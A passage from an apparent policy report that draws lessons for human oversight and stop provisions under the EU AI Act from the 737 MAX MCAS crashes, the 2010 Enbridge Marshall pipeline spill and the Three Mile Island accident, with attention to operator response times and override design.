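| Outcome | Landed after about 90 minutes | Crashed after about 13 minutes, killing 189 | Crashed after about six minutes, killing 157 |

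#### The flight that landed

Before the flight on 28 October, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of the Lion Air aircraft. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued until the aircraft landed. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered this and several more inputs with their electric trim before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

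A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. The captain used the cutout switches to cut out the trim, then put them back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. The captain cut out the trim again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. They also worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser.

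This flight is the best evidence that Boeing's procedure could work. But the crew had an extra person who was free to watch, and they needed several activations to identify the fault. The captain also helped diagnose it by testing the switches, which showed that the problem came and went with the electric trim. In the maintenance log, he reported the disagreeing displays and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or that he had used the cutout switches. The next crew therefore took over the aircraft without knowing about the fault or the remedy.

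#### Lion Air 610

The next morning's flight began in the same way. MCAS trimmed the nose down after the flaps came up, the pilots trimmed it back, and MCAS activated again about five seconds later. They corrected this too and extended the flaps for almost two minutes. That stopped MCAS, which could not operate with the flaps out, but nothing suggests that the crew knew it would. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming the nose down again.

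Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered each input but did not fully cancel the last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea. They never used the cutout switches, according to AirlineRatings' account of Indonesia's final report. Both pilots were experienced on 737s, the captain with more than 5,100 hours and the first officer with more than 4,200.

As Boeing had assumed, the crew felt the column grow heavy and trimmed repeatedly. Boeing had also expected them to conclude that the stabiliser was running away, but they did not. A textbook runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and then paused for five seconds, so each successful correction made the fault look less like the one they had trained for. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after only two MCAS activations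 if the pilot did not counter them.

Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators blamed the Lion Air Flight 610 crash on design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in the investigators' report.

#### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the MAX's flight manual. Pilots were to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, move the switches to cutout and leave them there. According to a note, they could first use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the column. The Ethiopian crew, flying four months later, had therefore received information that Lion Air's crews had lacked.

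They had little time to use it. Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees and the captain's stick shaker started. Disagreement messages for speed and altitude followed within seven seconds, but the pilots never mentioned them. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded at just over 1,000 feet above the ground. He had set a target speed of 238 knots, but the false sensor reading produced a false minimum speed above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds.

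With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS activated for nine seconds. It moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units of trim to 2.1 (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The captain was soon pulling with 100 to 125 pounds of force but applied only about two seconds of electric trim. When MCAS activated again, the captain trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which cancelled the second input but not the first.

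The first officer suggested the cutout, and the crew moved the switches during those nine seconds. According to BEA, the stabiliser was then at 2.3 units and the captain was still pulling with 80 pounds of force. The aircraft was 9,100 feet above sea level but only about 1,500 feet above the airport. It was flying at 332 knots, with its engines still at take-off thrust.

About half a minute later the pilots apparently unfolded the handles of the trim wheels. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the cockpit recording captured both of them straining to turn a wheel and saying it was not working. The aircraft accelerated to between 360 and 375 knots, and the overspeed warning sounded.

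Thirty-two seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim. These could have moved the stabiliser only if the switches were no longer in cutout. The crew had presumably turned the motor back on because they could not trim by hand. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

### The state the cutout left

The Ethiopian crew's stop function kept MCAS from moving the stabiliser for more than two minutes, but the pilots still could not fly the aircraft safely. The stabiliser was well out of trim, and the air pressed harder on it as the engines kept accelerating the aircraft. By moving the switches, the crew had also cut off power to the electric trim motor, the only tool strong enough to correct the trim.

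The order of the steps therefore mattered as much as the switches, as it does when operators shut down a chemical plant. If the crew had first used the electric trim until the column felt light, reduced the thrust and then moved the switches, they could probably have flown on by hand. The Lion Air crew of 28 October countered the inputs with electric trim before cutting it out, which is probably why the hand wheel was enough for them. But the FAA's instructions presented the most important step, using the electric trim first, as optional.

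The switches also cut off the pilots' powered trim along with MCAS, whereas a control that blocked only automatic commands would have stopped MCAS and left the powered trim available. The cutout also fell short of the machine builders' rule on resets, because when the Ethiopian crew restored their own trim, they restored MCAS too. Both faults contributed to this crash. Perez finds that none of the forty AI governance instruments in that survey fully explains what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume.

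The cutout switches would satisfy the AI Act's stop-button rule if only the automatic function had to be safe, but not if the aircraft had to be safe too. A regulator who inspected the switches on the ground would have seen no difference between the two requirements.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019*, published by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) in December 2022, attributes the loss of control to MCAS acting on a false reading from a single sensor. According to BEA, every contributing factor the report lists concerns MCAS. These factors include Boeing's failure to provide procedures for MCAS in training or in the crew manual, and its failure to answer safety questions from the airline.

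The American and French agencies agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the bureau had neglected the crew's performance. Most of BEA's criticism concerns the minutes before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker started, the pilots should have switched off the autopilot and the automatic thrust, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot and neither pilot touched the thrust. They did not run the checklist for unreliable airspeed and hardly spoke to each other about what was wrong. The first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed. Later the pilots trimmed too little and left the thrust too high, and BEA thinks this made the forces on both the column and the trim wheel unmanageable.

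The NTSB went further, arguing that correct use of the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", in comments quoted by Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. It also called the bureau's finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The NTSB complained that the final report left out evidence that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane.

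The agencies also argued about the process. International rules entitle the NTSB to review such a report and comment on it. The NTSB had commented on a draft, but *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (The Jakarta Post, 2023) reports that its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the agency never had the chance to review the final version. When the bureau left out the NTSB's comments, the NTSB published them itself, which it called an "unusual step" (NTSB, 2022).

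All three agencies had national interests at stake. Ethiopia owns the airline, the United States is home to Boeing and certified the aircraft, and France is home to Boeing's main competitor. The French agency had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, so its agreement with the Americans about the crew is more telling. Its account is also hard to dismiss because it is specific and rests largely on the flight recorders.

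But several of the crew's problems came from the same broken sensor. It set off the stall warning, made the autopilot target a dangerous speed, triggered MCAS and, as BEA itself explains, kept the automatic thrust at its take-off setting. The crew should have noticed the thrust, but they were dealing with all four problems while pulling on the control column with a force greater than the weight of a large suitcase. BEA accepts that this effort probably reduced their awareness and ability to think.

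Whether the crew had been prepared depends on whether written instructions count as preparation. Regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required training in them. Ethiopian Airlines distributed them through an electronic document system, and BEA objects that the airline could not tell whether its crews had read or understood them. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, according to the House committee, but had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, so the crew evidently knew of the remedy, but they had not practised its steps in order with the stick shaker going and the control column getting heavier.

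The NTSB's two positions are compatible. In 2019 it criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond in a way that three crews did not, and in 2022 it held that a better response would have saved one of the three crews' aircraft. A procedure can work in principle and still be a poor basis for certification if ordinary crews are unlikely to carry it out in time. The NTSB had noted the relevant standard in 2019, that experts generally want designs that limit the consequences of human error.

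### Changes to the aircraft, the training and the rules

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. In November 2020 the FAA allowed it to fly again with new software, which compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On all three flights the sensors differed by much more than that. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack is high, and it cannot move the stabiliser beyond the point where the pilots can hold the nose up with the column alone. The redesign relies much less on the cutout switches, because the crew can still fly the aircraft without taking any special action.

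The FAA also required pilots to train in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX. Boeing had sold the aircraft on the promise that pilots of the previous 737 would need only computer-based lessons. The new training covered MCAS, trimming by hand, a runaway stabiliser and the confusing alerts that a failed sensor produces.

Changing how manufacturers justify their assumptions about pilots was harder. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked that Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert a failure could cause, and that manufacturers of other airliners do the same wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots. It also wanted validated methods for testing such assumptions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that the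 existing ways of assessing human error in a design were not "very satisfactory".

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times, and to obtain the data and assumptions behind those assessments. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. In 2022 Congress required the MAX to have a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadline depends on when the FAA certifies the largest model, the MAX 10.

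In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety for airliners to expressly prohibit any single failure from leading to a catastrophic condition. Previously, this principle had rested on guidance. The revised rule would rule out a design like the original MCAS only if the manufacturer rated its failure as catastrophic, and Boeing did not, because it expected the pilots to step in. The requirement for realistic response times is therefore the more important protection. Congress did not replace the four seconds with another number, so a manufacturer still has to show how long a crew would take to respond to each failure.

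## The 2010 Enbridge pipeline rupture and the ten-minute shutdown rule

In July 2010, the operators of an Enbridge oil pipeline in Michigan had about ten hours in which they could have prevented most of a spill, whereas the two 737 MAX crews who crashed had only minutes to work out what was wrong. The operators could stop the pumps and close valves from their desks, and most of them had years of experience. Enbridge also required them to shut a line down if they could not resolve a problem within ten minutes. But they did not realise that the pipe had broken, and they restarted the line twice.

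Line 6B, a 30-inch pipe, carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Enbridge ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), about 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres) escaped near Marshall and reached the Kalamazoo River. Enbridge pumped 81% of that oil, 683,436 gallons, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the estimated clean-up cost had reached $767 million by October 2011.

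### Seventeen hours

Enbridge had planned to stop the line for ten hours to suit its delivery schedule. The pipe, which had corrosion and fatigue cracks, split in the last minute of that shutdown, when operators expect unusual pressure readings anyway. The table uses Michigan time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures. The nearby Marshall pump station shuts down automatically, and three alarms appear in Edmonton. |
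| By 6:03 p.m. | The leak-detection software raises its most serious alarm. |
| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst blames a gap in the oil. The alarm soon clears by itself. |
| 8:00–8:30 p.m. | The night shift takes over. |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or crude oil. |
| 26 July, 4:04 a.m. | The night shift restarts the line. |
| 5:03 a.m. | The night shift stops it. |
| 7:20 a.m. | The night shift restarts it again. |
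| 7:52 a.m. | The night shift stops it again. |
| 8:00–8:30 a.m. | The day shift takes over. |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager agrees to a third restart. |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company employee phones to report oil in a creek. |
| 11:18 a.m. | Enbridge closes valves on both sides of the break. |

Nearly all of the 17 hours went on diagnosis, and once the staff knew about the rupture, they needed only about a minute to act. Enbridge's emergency plan had allowed eight minutes for recognising a leak and closing the valves, and the company used that figure to estimate the worst spill it had to prepare for. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots, and neither company had shown that people would respond that quickly to a confusing set of alarms.

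The shift changes made diagnosis harder. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information but did not require them to write it down. The night operator knew about the planned restart but had not heard about the alarms. One of the two night shift leads, who supervised the operators, said nobody had mentioned the alarm, the shutdown or the restart. The day operator looked back through the data, saw the sharp fall in pressure at Marshall and told a shift lead. The day shift then asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe, and the manager did not think it necessary.

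### How the staff explained the alarms

The equipment detected the rupture within minutes, and the staff noticed and discussed the alarms. Their main failure was that they misinterpreted them. They did not face a flood of alarms like the one at Three Mile Island.

Enbridge's control-room staff believed the line had a "column separation", a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the pipe full of liquid. Operators clear one by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil. A rupture produces similar readings, but operators need to respond to it by stopping the pumps.

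Column separation was a plausible explanation to people who saw it often and had hardly ever seen a rupture. One analyst told investigators that it accounted for three in five calls in a typical shift. The night staff also expected a difficult restart, because one pump station was out of service for a pipe inspection and they thought a lot of oil had drained out at the delivery points.

But that explanation did not fit the location, because column separation usually occurs around changes in elevation and the land near Marshall is fairly flat. Line 6B had set off only three such alarms in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. Operators could have checked both facts in the control system, but the NTSB found that they did not do so before accepting the analysts' explanation.

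The leak-detection software made the mistake easier to make. It compared measured flows and pressures with expected ones. A ruptured pipe loses oil, which leaves a void, and the software showed such a void as column separation. Under Enbridge's procedure, analysts were to treat the software as unreliable whenever column separation was present. A large leak could therefore produce the same reading that staff took as a reason to dismiss the leak alarm.

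Stopping the line also cleared the alarm, because the alarm worked only while oil was flowing. The head of the software group said this was common knowledge, but neither the operators' procedures nor the analysts' mentioned it. Both evening operators stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm had cleared. As with the stall warning on Air France 447, the alarm could stop either because the danger had passed or because the system could no longer detect it.

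Under one of Enbridge's procedures, if pressure did not build along the line during a restart, operators had to check whether the line had held its pressure while it was stopped. They were to treat the problem as a confirmed leak if it had, and as a suspected column separation if it had not. A pipe that broke during the shutdown could not hold its pressure, so operators following this procedure would wrongly treat the break as a suspected column separation.

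The first restart produced much stronger evidence of a leak. The pressure leaving Marshall never rose above 3 pounds per square inch, compared with 486 just before the rupture. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons. Under another Enbridge procedure, a shortfall of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak. The operator told the terminal that the line had probably drained, "or else I'm leaking". The evening shift's mistake is understandable, but the second restart is much harder to defend, because an hour of pumping had already failed to fill the supposed gap in the line.

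Staff at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, misread alarms in a similar way in November 2014. Perez quotes the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that the control system began to signal high pressure at 2:51 a.m. The staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, mostly water, collecting in the vent pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. In both control rooms, people mistook a rare emergency for a common problem they had learned to expect, because both produced the same signs.

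The leak-detection software was a conventional model of the pipe's hydraulics, but anyone overseeing an AI system whose alarms usually have a harmless cause could make the same mistake. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, but does not specify which explanation to rule out first. Enbridge's procedures had the same gap. The NTSB criticised them for not requiring staff to rule out a leak, which has far worse consequences, before considering column separation.

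### Where the ten minutes came from

Enbridge adopted the ten-minute rule after a similar accident in March 1991, when its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. The Edmonton staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. Enbridge then told its regulator that operators would shut down and isolate a line if they saw abnormal pressures or flows "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period".

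The rule's strength is that an operator does not have to prove there is a leak, since ten minutes of uncertainty are enough. The same phrase also creates a weakness, because a convincing reason, right or wrong, appears to remove the need to stop, and the staff in 1991 also had a reason.

Enbridge had partly dealt with this weakness. Its procedure for suspected column separation gave staff only ten minutes to refill the gap, even if they were right about the cause. If they failed, they had to stop the line and close its main valves, and the shift lead had to get field staff to check for a leak. They could restart only if the check found no leak and the on-call supervisor agreed.

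The night shift got around this limit with a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent out for comment in May 2010. The draft covered starting a line with a "known" column separation. Staff would calculate how long the gap would take to fill, and the ten minutes would begin only after that. They had used the procedure once before, on a line they knew was empty because Enbridge had deliberately drained it into storage tanks, but at Marshall they were guessing at the cause.

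The draft also required the calculation before the restart, but one of the night shift leads did it after the pumps were already running. The lead estimated about 20 minutes, but the line ran for 59. The other shift lead later called the on-call supervisor, who said they could either treat the alarms as a leak, or treat them as column separation and try again. The supervisor chose to try again, although nobody had inspected the pipe since the first attempt, and the line ran for another 32 minutes.

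The NTSB concluded that the control room had developed a "culture of deviance", a term from research into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The night shift, however, looked for a procedure that would let them continue past it, and found one that managers had circulated and not forbidden them to use. A company that wants a firm time limit therefore has to control the exceptions as carefully as the limit.

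Managers had meanwhile come to rely on the rule, confident that any leak would have limited consequences because staff would stop the line within ten minutes. They also expected the public to report a spill. "We haven't had any phone calls," the regional manager said on the second morning. Residents had been calling 911 since the previous evening, but the firefighters had looked for natural gas, found none, and had not contacted Enbridge.

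### Who made the decision

The operators had the authority to stop the line for any safety reason and, according to the NTSB, could do so without fear of repercussions. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign this kind of authority. But in practice, the decision shifted to the leak-detection analysts, outside the control room's chain of command.

Enbridge had created the analysts' job two years earlier. Analysts were supposed to judge whether the software was working, but the control room expected them to call each alarm "valid" or "false". Staff could restart a line without approval if the analyst called the alarm false, but needed permission from the on-call supervisor or regional management if the analyst called it valid. Under the analysts' flowchart, which used neither word, the operator decided whether to start the line. The night analyst called the alarms false and later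 told investigators that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether the line was leaking. The analyst and the operator could each think that the other was responsible for ruling out a leak.

Lack of experience does not explain this well. The night analyst had spent 20 years as a pipeline operator. The night operator had only three and a half years' experience but said after the second restart that "it looks like a leak". An operator at the Sarnia terminal, who could see the line's readings, also suspected a leak and told both shift leads and the analyst. The analyst dismissed the concern, and the terminal operator, who was busy with other problems, did not pursue it.

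The NTSB thought the analyst had become the team's leader in practice and the supervisor had deferred to someone who seemed to know more. The agency compared this with a 1990 collision at Detroit's airport, where a captain just back from a long absence relied on the first officer to navigate in poor visibility. The first officer unknowingly guided the aircraft onto an active runway, and a departing aircraft hit it.

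The NTSB listed inadequate training of control room staff among the organisational failures behind the long release. Operators practised leaks on a simulator once a year, but it did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms. Operators had to requalify every three years, but shift leads, analysts and supervisors did not, and the groups never trained together. More practice at recognising leaks would probably have helped the evening shift, but less so the night operator, who already suspected a leak and needed a way to turn that suspicion into a decision. The NTSB therefore recommended that pipeline staff train in teams, as airline crews do.

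Enbridge later banned staff from overriding approved procedures, introduced written handovers and doubled the number of emergency simulator sessions. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. This stops them from proposing a restart, but the control room still depends on their judgment of the alarm. Canada's National Energy Board later checked the Edmonton control room and also noted that staff had repeatedly misinterpreted alarms and departed from approved procedures.

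### Control-room and valve rules

In 2005 the NTSB studied 13 accidents on liquid pipelines and found that operators were slow to recognise the leak in ten of them. Congress ordered reforms the next year, and in 2009 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates American pipelines, issued a rule on control rooms. It requires companies to limit operators' fatigue, review their alarms and follow an industry guide to screen design. Companies did not have to comply until August 2011, a year after the Marshall spill.

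The 2009 rule probably would not have prevented the spill. A review of alarms might have shown how often staff blamed column separation, but the main problem was how they reached a decision as a group. After the Marshall spill, the NTSB asked PHMSA to require team training and to extend the qualification rules to everyone who takes part in operating decisions. In July 2012, PHMSA proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million against Enbridge for 24 violations, 11 of which concerned the control room's failure to follow procedures.

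PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022), a rule that cites the Marshall investigation, requires companies to fit "rupture-mitigation valves", or equivalent technology, to most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches across, according to PHMSA's *Valve Installation & Rupture Detection Standards* (2022). This requirement does not apply to most old pipes, such as one laid in 1969 like Line 6B, until a company replaces them. When an operator observes or hears of a release that may indicate a rupture, the company must respond as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes.

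Thirty minutes is three times Enbridge's own limit. A line pumped at the rate of the first restart would take in almost 200,000 gallons in that time. Even so, this limit would have prevented most of the Marshall spill if the time ran from the first alarms, because it would have expired more than nine hours before the first restart. If the time ran from when staff concluded that the pipe had ruptured, Enbridge would have met the limit, since the company closed the valves a minute after the phone call. A limit on closing valves does little if the control room has not recognised the leak, so the time allowed for identifying a rupture matters at least as much.

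Industry challenged the 2022 rule in court. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down for gathering lines, which collect oil and gas from production sites, but left it in place for other pipelines. PHMSA issued technical corrections that August. After a petition to reconsider them, PHMSA (2024) amended the regulations again to reflect the court's decision, effective 28 June 2024.

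### Who may shut down a process plant

Laws for refineries and chemical plants are more specific about who performs a shutdown. Perez explains that under the US process safety rule, a plant's written procedures must assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who have to carry it out in a safe and timely manner. This makes sense where a badly performed shutdown can cause a release. But the person who first sees the danger may not be a qualified operator. Other employees have only a right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, which protects them but doesn't shut down the plant.

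California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Since October 2017, its refineries have had to guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. The rule covers only petroleum refineries, so it does not apply to a pipeline or a waterworks.

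The Sarnia terminal operator spoke up, but the analyst dismissed the warning, which suggests that a right to recommend is not enough. A stronger rule would also require someone to record the recommendation and check it against the evidence before the process continues. A deployer could apply this to an AI system by letting any employee who sees a problem call for a stop and requiring the overseer to answer.

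Public officials usually have less direct power. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The EU's Seveso Directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, requires national authorities to prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers suit a plant that stays dangerous for weeks, but they are too slow for an emergency such as a rapid rise in pressure.

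For faster failures, plants rely on automatic shutdowns, called safety instrumented systems. The international standard for them in the process industries is IEC 61511. Under such standards, engineers define the conditions that trigger a shutdown, the response to each and the reliability required. They therefore decide in advance, without time pressure, what evidence is enough for a stop. Automatic shutdown is one layer of protection, along with the operator's response to an alarm, relief valves and physical containment.

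Automatic shutdowns have weaknesses too. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An automatic limit can also trip for harmless reasons, and on a pipeline it would have to allow for the unusual pressures of every start and stop.

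At Marshall, an automatic stop would also have had to prevent a restart. The pump station shut itself down as the pipe broke, and ten hours later the night shift turned the pumps back on. Enbridge's approved procedure already required a field check for leaks before a restart, but the pumps would run without one. If the control system had locked the pumps until someone confirmed the check, the night shift would have had to send a person to Marshall before pumping any more oil.

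## Three Mile Island and nuclear rules on operator response time

On 28 March 1979, automatic safety equipment at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania correctly started pumping water into a reactor that was losing coolant. The operators cut the flow because they thought the reactor had too much water. It actually had too little, and the heat severely damaged its core. Enbridge's night shift made the opposite mistake by running pumps that it should have stopped.

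Nuclear regulators address the time operators need more fully than the AI Act does. Some specify how long a plant must cope without human help, and some ask companies to show that operators can do what the safety analysis assumes.

### A valve stuck open

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it liquid well above its normal boiling point. This water passed its heat to a second circuit, which made steam for the turbine. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

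The table counts from the moment the first pump stopped.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically. |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but stays open. |
| 2 minutes | Two high-pressure pumps start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator turns one pump off and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. |
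| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor system begins to boil. |
| About 1 hour 14 minutes | The operators start turning off the four pumps that circulate water through the core, because they are shaking violently. |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak. |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | They turn the high-pressure pumps back up, but only for 18 minutes. |

The automatic shutdown worked, unlike the manual one at Chernobyl seven years later, but it did not make the reactor safe. The core still needed cooling because decaying radioactive material was producing about 6% as much heat as before. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The average loss of 320 gallons a minute was less than a third of what the safety pumps had been adding. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired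 by John Kemeny, concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the pumps' flow.

### Why the operators cut the flow

The operators judged how much water the reactor had by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds some steam above the water. At first, the level rose because the pumps added water faster than it escaped and the remaining water expanded as it heated. Later, steam forming in the reactor pushed more water into the tank. The gauge therefore showed plenty of water while the reactor was running short.

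The operators' training made this worse. Their instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because this makes the pressure hard to control and can damage equipment. Edward Frederick, who cut the flow, later testified that the rising water level had made him think too much water was being injected. Falling pressure pointed to a leak, but the operators had never seen low pressure with a high water level, either in the plant or in simulator training.

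The panel also misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed, because its light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. An AI control panel could mislead an overseer in the same way if it showed that the system had sent a command to stop a pump, but not whether water was still flowing.

The temperature in the pipe below the valve was better evidence. It reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F before the accident, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve first opened. Staff at Enbridge also attributed a sign of a serious problem to a familiar minor one.

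More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave the crew no useful information. The crew also spent time on closed valves that were blocking the emergency water supply to the second circuit. A maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Faust opened them after eight minutes. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

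Witnesses disagreed about who thought of closing the backup valve. It may have been an engineer from the reactor's supplier, who asked about it by telephone, or a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Frederick also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. The first two accounts credit someone who had not spent two hours working from the initial explanation. Similarly, a third pilot recognised the trim problem on the Lion Air flight that landed.

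The four men who handled the early stages of the accident all held licences from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The utility could have shown an inspector that they had the training and authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires.

### When an override makes things worse

Article 14 of the AI Act treats the power to override or stop a system as a protection. At Three Mile Island, the operators' use of that power caused the damage. But on Qantas 72 the automatic protection was wrong, and the pilots would have been safer if they had known how to disable the faulty data unit. Two accidents cannot show whether mistaken overrides or faulty protections are more common, but they suggest that a rule on overrides should distinguish between automation that runs a process and automation that protects it.

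An overseer at a waterworks should be able to reject the dose an AI controller chooses, but should probably not be able to disable, in a hurry, a cut-off that stops the dosing pump when chlorine gets too high. If that cut-off is a conventional device, Article 14 does not apply to it. If it uses AI, it may well count as a safety component of the water supply, which the Act classes as high-risk. Clause (d) would then provide for a person to override it, and the provider would have to argue that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow the override to be restricted.

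Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that operators should not be able to disable or turn down a working safety system while the signal that triggers it persists. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically and step in if it fails. Pressure at Three Mile Island was still falling when Frederick cut the flow, so a plant designed this way would probably have kept the pumps running.

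### Thirty minutes without an operator

ONR also expects a plant to need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fault calls for a safety system. Faults that develop faster need automatic protection, and designers have to make the equipment large enough to last, for example with enough cooling water. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests the same 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

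ONR based the figure on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and understand the situation least. It did not use measurements of how long operators take. At Three Mile Island, the most damaging action came less than five minutes into the accident. The rule would have helped less with what followed, because the operators kept believing their mistaken explanation for another two hours.

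ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the plant's instruments show the operator that a safety system is needed, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused the fault. If the instruments take five minutes to detect a fault, ONR's starting point gives operators five more minutes.

To decide whether a safety analysis may rely on an operator, engineers first calculate the latest moment at which the safety system must start. They then estimate how long the operator needs to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response. Even if the estimate is only ten minutes, they must use 30:

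the longer of 30 minutes and (detection + diagnosis + planning) + action < latest safe start

The rule covers the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. For more severe accidents, and for estimates of a plant's overall risk, analysts may use realistic operator response times. ONR can also accept earlier operator action at an existing plant if the company shows that automation is not reasonably practicable. The company then needs clear alarms, simple actions, feedback on whether the actions worked, and regular training.

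ONR's example of a justified exception is a crane driver, who may need far less than 30 minutes to react to an alarm. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the response is always to stop the crane. A person overseeing an AI with a stop button might be in a similar position when closely supervising a single machine. Someone who checks a treatment plant's AI controller a few times a night needs more time, because they first have to find out what the plant is doing.

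### American time standards

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum response times that determined whether designers could leave an action to operators or had to automate it. According to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, these were simple rules with generous margins, meant for early design. If the process allowed less time than the minimum, the safety analysis could not count on the operator to act.

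The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track their figures. Tracking would matter for an AI system as well, since an update could change how quickly the system makes a dangerous error or how soon an overseer can notice one.

From 1978 the NRC considered imposing time criteria on every American plant. *Item B-17*, the NRC's record of the issue, gives a rough estimate from 1982. Staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These assumptions quantify the reasoning behind the 30-minute rule, since they make operators 100 times less reliable than the automation at first but only ten times less reliable later.

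Staff estimated that the change would cost $72 million for 143 plants, about $500,000 each, and would reduce each reactor's yearly chance of a core melt by roughly one in 2.6 million. They warned that the ratio of benefit to cost could be wrong by a factor of ten to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and procedures had dealt with the problem.

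### Proving that a person can act in time

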